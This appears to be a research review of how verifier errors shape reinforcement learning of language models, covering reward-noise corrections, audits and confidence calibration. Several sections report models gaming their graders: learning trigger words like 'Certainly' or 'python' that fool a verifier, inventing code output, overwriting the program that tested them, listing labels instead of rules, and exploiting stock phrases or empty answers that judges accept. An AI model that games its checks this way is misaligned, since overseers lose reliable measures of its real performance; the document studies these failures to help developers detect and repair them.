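Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so b began close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. A model can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, since no change in the answers would earn a reward.

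Two kinds of false positive made accuracy level off too early, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right one, *a* approached 1 by about step 50, and almost every answer earned the reward from then on. With the "Certainly" trigger, the models opened with that word and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. Qwen could still do the sums, but less reliably. When given 16 attempts at each question, it found the right answer to 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect verifier.

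Some of Qwen's improvement to 64.3% may not come from better arithmetic. The untrained model scored 20.6% with the sampling setting used in training, but 53.3% with a less random setting.

The "python" trigger caused a collapse because the models began to write Python code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

### Why the starting error rate predicts so little

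Egashira and colleagues explain these outcomes by how often the trigger appears at the start of training and by its conditional advantage at that point. The conditional advantage is the average GRPO advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the model's other answers to the same questions.

To test this account, they trained a separate OLMo model with each of about 60 three-token trigger phrases. The table shows four of them.

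| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, because the model learned them along with correct arithmetic. If the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was. The model stopped using "let me verify" before the false rewards could establish it, but "reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

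A conditional advantage of −0.13 is small. If all the questions were equally hard, it would mean that answers with the phrase were right about 11% of the time, compared with 16% for all answers. An engineer looking at the untrained model would see little sign of the later collapse.

Gupta and Joshi summarise this account as frequency multiplied by conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues don't multiply the two, and the product doesn't fit the four examples. The two phrases with positive products led to accuracies of about 70%, which fell between the accuracies for the two phrases with negative products.

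The same verifier error can also affect models differently. A small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier were perfect. Accepting nearly correct answers had caused a plateau in the two main models, but it made this one collapse at most of the tolerances tested. The model could already produce near misses, so it had little incentive to improve.

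A stricter verifier can lead to lower accuracy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The starting false-positive rate fell, but final accuracy was also lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

A trigger's effect on training also depends on how reliably it works. If the verifier accepts wrong "python" answers only with probability f, and almost all such answers are wrong, giving them earns an average reward of about f. Answering normally earns more once the model's normal accuracy exceeds f. With f = 0.5, training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. With f = 0.8, learning was much slower, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first before partly recovering. Gupta and Joshi attribute the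 result at f = 0.5 to a low conditional advantage. That can't be the direct cause, because conditional advantage depends on which answers are right and not on how often the verifier errs.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier can prevent some of the damage. When one was used every tenth step, models that would have plateaued were mostly just delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

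### Errors that don't reward a general habit

Some systematic errors do much less harm. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept some wrong programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or an extended set (about 105), and repeated each version five times.

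The original tests gave training rewards 8.37 percentage points higher than the extended tests did. But on problems the model hadn't trained on, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang puts the likely upper limit at 0.75. This is good evidence that the flawed tests did little harm in this experiment. However, training improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by less than three points even with the extended tests, so there was little improvement for the flawed tests to reduce.

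The false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. We would expect this if training makes all accepted programs more likely by the same factor. The model already made the same kinds of mistake before training, and Zhang found no sign that it learned a trick for passing the tests during training. For the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A mistake that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help with another's, so the model has no general habit to learn.

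A wrong answer key also rewards a particular answer to each question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang replaced the keys to mathematics problems with a model's own wrong answers, after removing those that turned out to be right. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures of right and wrong keys. Compared with training on correct keys, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were. On MATH-500, accuracy was 9.0 points lower with only wrong keys.

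J is a poor guide to these results. J is negative when every key is one of the model's own mistakes, and close to zero when the keys are random numbers that hardly any answer matches, so random-error theory predicts worse results in the first case. Yet the model trained on its own mistakes did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per question. Training on random keys lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points, depending on the test.

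The model exploited these wrong keys one question at a time, so Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to class them as errors that it can't exploit. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones, because it could easily repeat mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop. With several attempts per question, the trained model solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one, which suggests that it had become less likely to try other approaches.

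*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing views of false positives. One is that training is robust to them and any cheating comes from the starting model. The other is that training amplifies cheating. The results above are compatible with both views, because the outcome depends on whether a behaviour that earns a false reward on one question also earns one on others.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

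*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no training algorithm can find the right behaviour despite systematic errors without some assumption about those errors. In the paper's model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each one. A state is corrupt if the observed reward differs from the true one. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the true rewards.

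By the theorem, if any true rewards and any pattern of corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's. The proof pairs each possible world with its opposite, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both and loses in one any true reward it gains in the other.

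Suppose a verifier always gives one style of answer a reward of 1 and another style a reward of 0, and these rewards may be either correct or exactly reversed. A policy that always chooses the first style has no regret if the rewards are correct and the maximum regret if they are reversed. A policy that chooses each style half the time has half the maximum regret either way, and no policy has a better worst case.

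Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct an example with at most two corrupt states and many good ones, where the agent can move freely between states. An agent that maximises observed reward can still settle in a corrupt state, and so can one that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. If 100 states are open to corruption, both agents can lose 99% of the achievable reward, because the state that looks best may be corrupt.

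One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the observations are guaranteed to be correct. A trusted audit serves as a safe state. Adding more verifiers helps only if most of them remain reliable on the answers that fool the first.

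Another approach, called quantilisation, is to choose at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. When at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is as favourable as in the example above, the loss is at most about 6%. In a small simulated grid with four good squares and one corrupt square, an ordinary learning agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents had true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77.

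These results assume that the pattern of corruption is fixed. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change it, for example by editing its own verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a similar conclusion for language models in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts, and that audits can supply the missing information.

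### Larger models and natural verifiers

Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in one arithmetic task, so their results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. They saw the same pattern in a 250-step run with a 32-billion-parameter model, but didn't test much larger models. A larger model may be capable of more behaviours that could fool a verifier. It may also answer more questions correctly from the start, and so have less to gain from cheating. Zhang tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on short programs, so those results can't rule out exploitation by stronger models on longer tasks.

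Zhu and Kang corrected the natural errors in their sample of 600 database questions and trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. Training on the original version gave accuracies 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected one. This shows that natural errors can make large models less accurate, but not that the models learned a general trick for exploiting them.

Other natural verifiers do reward general tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that when a language-model judge tended to accept stock openings, 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. Both judges had these faults before training began.

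*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a logic task in which a model should find a general rule, such as "trains with red cars go east". The verifier checks only whether the output gives each example the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, didn't do this. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the training was responsible. But Gupta and Joshi report that when the researchers trained a model with this verifier, its reward and true performance began to diverge after about 250 steps.

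How often a behaviour occurs at the start seems to matter outside the arithmetic task too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could earn rewards by overwriting the program that tested them. Six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off instead.

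How often a model cheats at the start only weakly predicts when it will begin to cheat heavily. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a higher initial rate doesn't necessarily lead to heavy cheating sooner, and that the same starting model can begin cheating heavily at very different times under different training settings. Exact wording can also matter. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measured how often judges accept 14 types of meaningless answer, and found that the acceptance rate for a single phrase could differ from the average for its type by as much as 67 percentage points. An audit that reports only the average could therefore miss the phrase that a model later learns.

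## Do corrections for noisy rewards work in reinforcement learning?

Correcting noisy rewards has produced large gains in simulated games, but the same correction has no effect on standard GRPO when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Modified versions have raised language models' accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in tests with real reward models, although part of that gain may come from chance or from a change in training settings. No correction tested so far makes up for wrong answer keys.

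### Substitute rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought the backward correction into reinforcement learning. They replace each observed reward with a substitute whose average over the errors equals the true reward. For a verifier that gives 1 or 0, the substitute is

(observed reward − a)/J.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

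Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action, still finds the best policy with these substitutes. Their upper bound on the number of observations needed is proportional to 1/det(C)², where C is the noise matrix. With two reward levels, det(C) is J, so the bound is about twice as large at J = 0.7 as at J = 1, and 25 times as large at J = 0.2.

Their algorithm estimates the matrix by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation. It treats the most common reward as the true one and counts how often the others appear. This works only if the true reward is always the same for that action and situation, because otherwise the algorithm can't distinguish real variation from errors.

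They tested the method on Atari games with a standard learning algorithm. The table shows average scores when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

| Game | No correction | Corrected, known rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

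Wang and colleagues report improvements of 119.8% with known noise rates and 80.8% with estimated ones. These figures compare total scores, so games with high scores count most. With estimated rates, Carnival accounts for about 70% of the improvement, while scores barely changed on Phoenix and fell on Seaquest.

*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) introduces a later method that uses the fact that similar situations tend to have similar rewards. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the distribution of observed rewards in each situation. The critic divides the range of rewards into intervals, and the agent learns from the interval with the highest predicted probability. A more general version also estimates how many intervals to use. In 44 of 48 tests, one of the new methods had the best result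 or came within 5% of it, compared with 11 for the best earlier method.

Both ways of estimating the truth assume that errors vary when the same situation comes up again. A program that marks "1/2" wrong because its answer key says "0.5" will do so every time. Repeated grading would therefore suggest an error rate of zero, and a critic trained on the program's grades would learn to reject "1/2" too.

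### Why the correction cancels in GRPO

Let R be an observed reward, and let R̄ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the rewards in a GRPO group, so that an answer's advantage is (R − R̄)/σ. With substitute rewards, the difference from the average is

(R − a)/J − (R̄ − a)/J = (R − R̄)/J.

The standard deviation of the substitute rewards is σ/J if J is positive, so the advantage is

[(R − R̄)/J]/(σ/J) = (R − R̄)/σ,

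exactly as it was without the correction. For example, if the verifier accepts three answers out of eight, the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.29 and the rejected ones −0.77, whichever rewards the developer uses. El Mansouri and colleagues make the same point and add that a negative J reverses every advantage.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, keeps the factor 1/J. If the error rates are constant and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the factor only makes each update larger, as raising the learning rate would.

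With a penalty, the correction can change the final policy, because it strengthens the rewards but not the penalty. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.25, errors with J = 0.7 lowered the best policy's accuracy from 93% to 80%. Substitute rewards restore the accuracy to 93%, as does lowering the penalty weight to 0.175 without correcting any rewards.

Correction can do more when error rates vary between answers to the same question. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer written as a decimal but only 40% of those written as fractions, and never accepts a wrong answer. Training without a correction would favour decimals. Giving accepted fractions a reward of 2.5 would remove this preference, but the developer would have to know the acceptance rate for each format.

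The games differ from single graded answers because the agent's actions affect how many rewards it receives. In CartPole, an agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. If errors turned 70% of these rewards into −1, the average would be −0.4 per step, and the agent would do best to let the pole fall quickly. A constant shift in the rewards can therefore change which behavior is best. At the 0.7 noise level in Wang and colleagues' tests, DQN, a common algorithm, scored 17 out of 200 without correction and 186 with it. Some Atari games have three reward levels, and errors between three levels can do more than shift and rescale the average rewards.

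### Corrections designed for language models

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The backward correction uses the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, both corrections come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

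Weights of b for accepted answers and b − 1 for rejected ones show how one rate can be enough. Right answers then have an average weight of

(1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0,

and wrong ones have an average weight of

ab + (1 − a)(b − 1) = −J.

The updates therefore push the model away from wrong answers on average. But these weights are the ordinary rewards minus a constant, 1 − b, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. When error rates are constant, uncorrected updates already point in the right direction on average, so Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

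Cai and colleagues estimate b during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 50 answers out of 100, and the model rechecks five of the 50 rejected answers and finds that one is right. At that rate, about ten of the 50 rejections are mistakes. If all the accepted answers are right, there are about 60 right answers in total, and b is about 10/60, or 17%.

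Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. These errors vary from answer to answer, so the cancellation argument doesn't rule out a real improvement. But a correction that uses a single error rate can't undo them exactly, and some of the gain may come from steadier training. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

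For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide the substitute rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and half the answers right, the standard deviation is 0.71 for the substitute rewards and 0.50 for the true rewards. Dividing by 0.50 rather than 0.71 makes the advantages 42% larger, which restores the full gap between right and wrong answers.

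This estimate can fail in small groups. If the verifier accepts seven answers out of eight, the formula gives a negative variance at these error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive number, but if that number is very small, dividing by it would produce huge advantages.

Most of the experiments use Dr. GRPO with a penalty. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems. The first two rows use random errors with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and the other rows use the reward models whose error rates appeared earlier.

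| Model | Source of rewards | No correction | Corrected | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random errors | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random errors | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% | – |

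On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

The correction outperformed uncorrected training in all 25 comparisons, across several models and error rates, which is unlikely to be chance alone. But in Dr. GRPO it has the same effect as raising the learning rate and lowering the penalty weight. For AceMath-7B-RM, where J is 0.59, it is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1.7 and the penalty weight by 0.59. An experiment would have to compare the correction with uncorrected training that can also be given those settings to show that knowing the error rates helps.

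In the second row, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained without errors, which also suggests that the correction does more than remove errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it may act as regularisation, meaning it helps the model do better on new questions. Wang and colleagues also saw corrected rewards beat true ones in some games, and suggest that the added variation encouraged exploration.

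Another test shows how much chance can matter. El Mansouri and colleagues trained Qwen with GRPO on substitute rewards and kept the ordinary division by the standard deviation, which by the algebra above is the same as no correction. Yet accuracy was 72.8% with one reward model, compared with 76.5% for uncorrected training, and 73.1% with the other, compared with 72.4%. Because the two methods are equivalent, variation between runs explains the drop better than their interpretation, which is that both parts of their correction are necessary. The drop of 3.7 points is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points that the full correction produced in the same experiment.

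These corrections don't need very accurate error rates. An error in the estimate of a cancels when GRPO or Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, and in Dr. GRPO an error in the estimate of J only changes the size of the updates. Forecasters' best reports are much more sensitive to such errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests the forward correction on mathematics problems. For half of the problems, the answer key was one of the model's own wrong answers. Zhu and Kang gave the correction the true error rate, but it did only about as well as ordinary GRPO. They also tried four other variants of GRPO, including some that change the clipping or discard groups in which every answer has the same reward. All five methods performed 3.1% to 7.3% worse than training with correct keys.

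An average error rate does not help here because J differs between questions. If the comparisons are perfect, J is 1 on questions with correct keys and negative on questions whose key is one of the model's own mistakes. A proper correction would leave the rewards unchanged in the first group and reverse them in the second. Applying the same rate to both groups still rewards the wrong answers. A developer who knew which keys were wrong could correct the rewards, but could also remove those questions.

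Zhu and Kang found the same problem with real mistakes in database questions, with the correction's error rate set to 62%. Models trained this way were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected keys, and they didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. This is strong evidence against using one average error rate for wrong keys, but it doesn't show that the method fails on the random errors it was designed for.

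According to Gupta and Joshi, no one has tested either language-model correction against errors that a model can learn to trigger. The algebra gives little reason to expect the corrections to work there. In the earlier "python" example, J is 0.95 before training, so the correction would barely change the updates, and once the model always used the word, there would be nothing left to correct.

### Repairing the evaluator

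More computation may not make up for a poor verifier. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that added verifier errors still lowered the accuracy of two small Qwen models when they wrote many more answers per question. Extra answers make the group average more precise without making the verifier's verdicts more accurate. The experiment varied the number of answers rather than the length of training, so it doesn't directly test Rad and colleagues' prediction that random errors mainly slow learning.

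The most common repair is to give rejected answers a second check. Suppose a rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 14% of right ones, so J is 0.86. A second verifier checks only the rejected answers, and it rejects 20% of the right ones and accepts 5% of the wrong ones. If the two verifiers' errors are independent, the combined false-negative rate falls to 2.8%, the false-positive rate rises to 5%, and J rises to 0.92. If the second verifier instead accepts 15% of the wrong answers, J falls to 0.82, so the extra check makes the rewards worse.

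TinyV, described earlier, uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters for this second check. xVerify is a more accurate verifier, which its developers tested against a popular rule-based checker. The table compares these and other repairs. Its figures come from Gupta and Joshi, except for the last row, which comes from Zhu and Kang.

| Repair | Gain in accuracy | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| TinyV rechecks rejected answers | 2.6 to 2.8 points | 6% more time per training step |
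| Language model rechecks rejected answers, Huang and colleagues | 2.3 points | 25.7% more training time |
| xVerify replaces a rule-based checker | 0.8 points | not stated |
| Extended tests for short Python problems | 0.2 points | not stated |
| Corrected keys for 600 database questions | 5.7% to 12.1% | at least two people per question |

The models and tasks differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But the pattern fits the analysis of random errors, in which a higher J mostly speeds up learning. The largest gains came from repairing wrong keys, which changing the updates could not fix. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so its gain could shrink if a stronger model learned to trigger its mistakes.

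Repairing a key requires a reliable source of right answers. For the database questions, one researcher proposed a correction, a second checked it, and a third joined when they disagreed. For the mathematics problems, Zhu and Kang had a language model list every valid answer, then used a program and another language model to check whether the supposedly wrong keys matched any of them. A manual check of 100 of the final verdicts found no mistakes, so the error rate is probably below about 3%.

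A developer can also focus repairs on the test suites that most often reward wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang could predict which suites these would be by checking 16 sample programs for each task. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. In that experiment, however, replacing all the original tests with stricter ones had hardly improved accuracy on new problems, so even well-targeted repairs may bring little benefit.

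Repairs can help much more with errors that the model learns to trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a judge to reject meaningless phrases that had fooled it. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The repaired judge also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found phrases that the repaired judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a model that trained for longer might find them too.

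### Using a trusted verifier some of the time

A developer may have a reliable verifier that is too expensive to use on every answer. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using such a verifier on every tenth step was enough to counter most plateaus, but countering the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

The average rewards help to explain the difference. If a share s of the steps use the perfect verifier, a wrong answer containing "python" still earns an average reward of 1 − s. Answering normally therefore earns more reward only if the model is right more than 90% of the time when s = 0.1, or more than 50% of the time when s = 0.5. The plateaus are easier to prevent because a model can include "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. Once every answer includes "Certainly", the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward and no longer affects GRPO's updates.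 The model can then learn arithmetic from the remaining steps, though more slowly.

The audit method for forecasts also suits a trusted verifier. If it checks a random share s of the answers, each checked answer gets, on top of the faulty verifier's reward, an additional

(true reward − observed reward)/s.

When the trusted verifier checks a tenth of the answers (s = 0.1), a wrong answer that the faulty verifier accepts gets a reward of −9 if it is checked and 1 if it isn't. The average is zero, even if the model has learned to trigger the error. GRPO would distort these rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the method suits Dr. GRPO better, which skips that step. The rewards also vary widely when checks are rare, which slows learning. Checking half the answers would shrink the penalty from 9 to 1.

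## What confidence does a model learn to state when its answers are graded imperfectly?

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) proposed RLCR, in which the model writes an answer and then its confidence, the probability that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. A verifier judges whether the answer is right, so its mistakes affect both parts of the reward.

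### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Let c be the stated confidence and s the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. An accepted answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², which is 2c − c², and a rejected one earns −c². The expected reward is

s(2c − c²) − (1 − s)c² = s² − (c − s)².

The best confidence is therefore s, which gives an expected reward of s². Because s² rises with s, the model also gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer that the verifier is most likely to accept.

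Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be rejected and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss brings this problem back, even with the other part of the reward in place. An answer with a 50% chance of acceptance would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be rejected, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. Training would therefore favor the rejected answer over any answer with less than about a 65% chance of acceptance. Damani and colleagues show that other strictly proper rules work if they are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

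### What measured error rates would do

If the verifier's errors are random, s = a + Jp for an answer that has probability p of being right. The table applies this formula to the two verifiers whose MATH-500 error rates appeared earlier: a rule-based checker (a = 0, b = 0.104) and a language-model judge (a = 0.336, b = 0.162).

| Chance that the answer is right | Best confidence, rule-based checker | Best confidence, language-model judge |
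|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 59% |
| 90% | 81% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% | 84% |

The checker makes the model underconfident about every answer that has some chance of being right. The judge makes it underconfident about answers with more than a 67% chance of being right and overconfident about the rest.

The same answer is best under both verifiers, but the judge gives the model less incentive to find it. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.56 more than one with a 50% chance under a perfect verifier, but only 0.28 more under the judge.

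The distorted numbers matter most when someone compares them with a fixed threshold. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing an answer with "I do not know" if its probability is below 10%. A model that had fully adapted to the judge would never state less than 34%, so this rule would never apply. The model would also never state 90% or more, so a user who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence would never get one.

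### When the verifier favours some kinds of answer

A judge's systematic errors can change which answer a model gives, as well as the confidence it states. Suppose a model can give a short answer that is right 80% of the time or a long, technical one that is right 60% of the time. The judge misgrades 10% of right short answers and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts every right long answer, but also 70% of the wrong ones. Overall, it accepts the short answer 74% of the time and the long one 88% of the time. The model therefore learns to give the long answer and say it is 88% sure, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

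The worst case is a grading error that the model can trigger at will. If Egashira and colleagues' "python" models had been trained with RLCR, they would have scored best by stating 100% confidence, even though almost all their answers were wrong.

Some methods explicitly target the judge's opinion. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains a model to score its own response on five attributes and rewards it for matching an external judge's scores. If the judge overrates long answers, the model can learn to overrate its own long answers too.

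### Checking calibration with the same verifier

Researchers often report the expected calibration error. To compute it, they group answers with similar stated confidence, find the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of answers that are right, and average the gaps.

Suppose a model trained with the language-model judge answers 1,000 questions. Half its answers are certainly right and half are certainly wrong, and it states 83.8% confidence for the first half and 33.6% for the second. On average the judge accepts 419 of the 500 right answers and 168 of the 500 wrong ones. These shares match the stated confidences, so the calibration error measured with the judge's grades is about zero. Against the truth, the stated confidences are off by 16.2 and 33.6 points, which gives a calibration error of about 25 points. A model that honestly stated 100% and 0% would have no calibration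 error against the truth but an error of about 25 points against the judge's grades.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar problem with majority-vote labels. A model can be successfully calibrated to these labels and still estimate the wrong quantity, because they don't show how much the annotators disagreed.

A small independent audit can reveal the gap. If 84% of the answers in a group are right, the chance that 20 randomly chosen ones are all right is only about 3%. So if a careful audit of 20 randomly chosen answers with a stated confidence of 84% finds no mistakes, the model is probably underconfident about such answers.

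The check needs to make different mistakes from the verifier. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that a bias shared by the measure of confidence and the measure of correctness systematically distorts evaluations. In tests of seven ways to measure correctness, they found this distortion when both measures were biased by answer length. Language-model judges were the least biased by length, though they can share other biases with the model.

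Auditing only accepted answers isn't enough either. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) counts a proof as accepted if at least two of three GPT-5.5 votes approve it. One of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but as many as a quarter of accepted proofs could still be wrong, and the check didn't cover correct proofs that the votes rejected.

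### Recovering the chance that an answer is right

If the verifier's error rates are known, the stated confidence can be converted back with

p = (c − a)/J.

For the judge above, a stated 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.336)/0.502, or about 73%, and 83.8% becomes 100%. A stated 90% becomes 112%, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be wrong.

The formula works only if the model has learned the verifier's acceptance rates accurately, the error rates are the same for every answer and describe the model's current answers, and J isn't zero. When J is small, the formula magnifies mistakes. With this judge, a stated confidence 5 points too high gives a result 10 points too high.

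Constant error rates are probably the hardest condition to meet. Gupta and Joshi report false-negative rates of 0.6% for the easiest problems and 49.0% for the hardest. Ignoring false positives, a model certain of its answers should therefore state about 99% confidence on the easiest problems and 51% on the hardest. If right answers were split equally between these two groups, the average false-negative rate would be 24.8%. Using that average, the formula would convert the two stated confidences to 132% and 68%, although the model was certain in both cases.

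Another option is to correct the measured calibration instead of the stated confidence. If the verifier accepts a share f of the answers in a confidence group, (f − a)/J estimates the share that are right. This doesn't assume that the model has learned anything about the verifier. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a correction of this kind for classifiers whose wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. The correction requires only the average error rate in each group, not knowledge of which labels are wrong.

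### Experiments on trained confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They also trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later tested RLCR on more models and a harder mix of mathematics tests. The table compares RLCR with training that rewards only right answers.

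| Experiment | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 points | 3 points |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 points | 10 points |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40 points | 22 points |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 32 points | 16 points |
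| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 35 points | 29 points |

RLCR improved calibration in every case, but accuracy fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than seven points. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. The model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR had an average calibration error of 21 points on six other datasets, compared with 46 after ordinary training.

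The 3-point result on HotpotQA shows that the model learned to predict its grader's verdicts well. The grader checked for an exact string match. If it rejected 10% of right answers at random and accepted no wrong ones, a model that stated 90% confidence whenever it was certain would appear perfectly calibrated.

Lee and Lee's own method did better than RLCR on both accuracy and calibration. It asks the model for a second confidence, in its reasoning. After a right answer, the model loses reward if the two confidences differ, and after a wrong one it loses reward for having been confident in its reasoning. These penalties make the reward improper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right. Part of the improvement may therefore come from lowering the confidence of models that started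 out overconfident. This method would need a different formula for recovering p from c.

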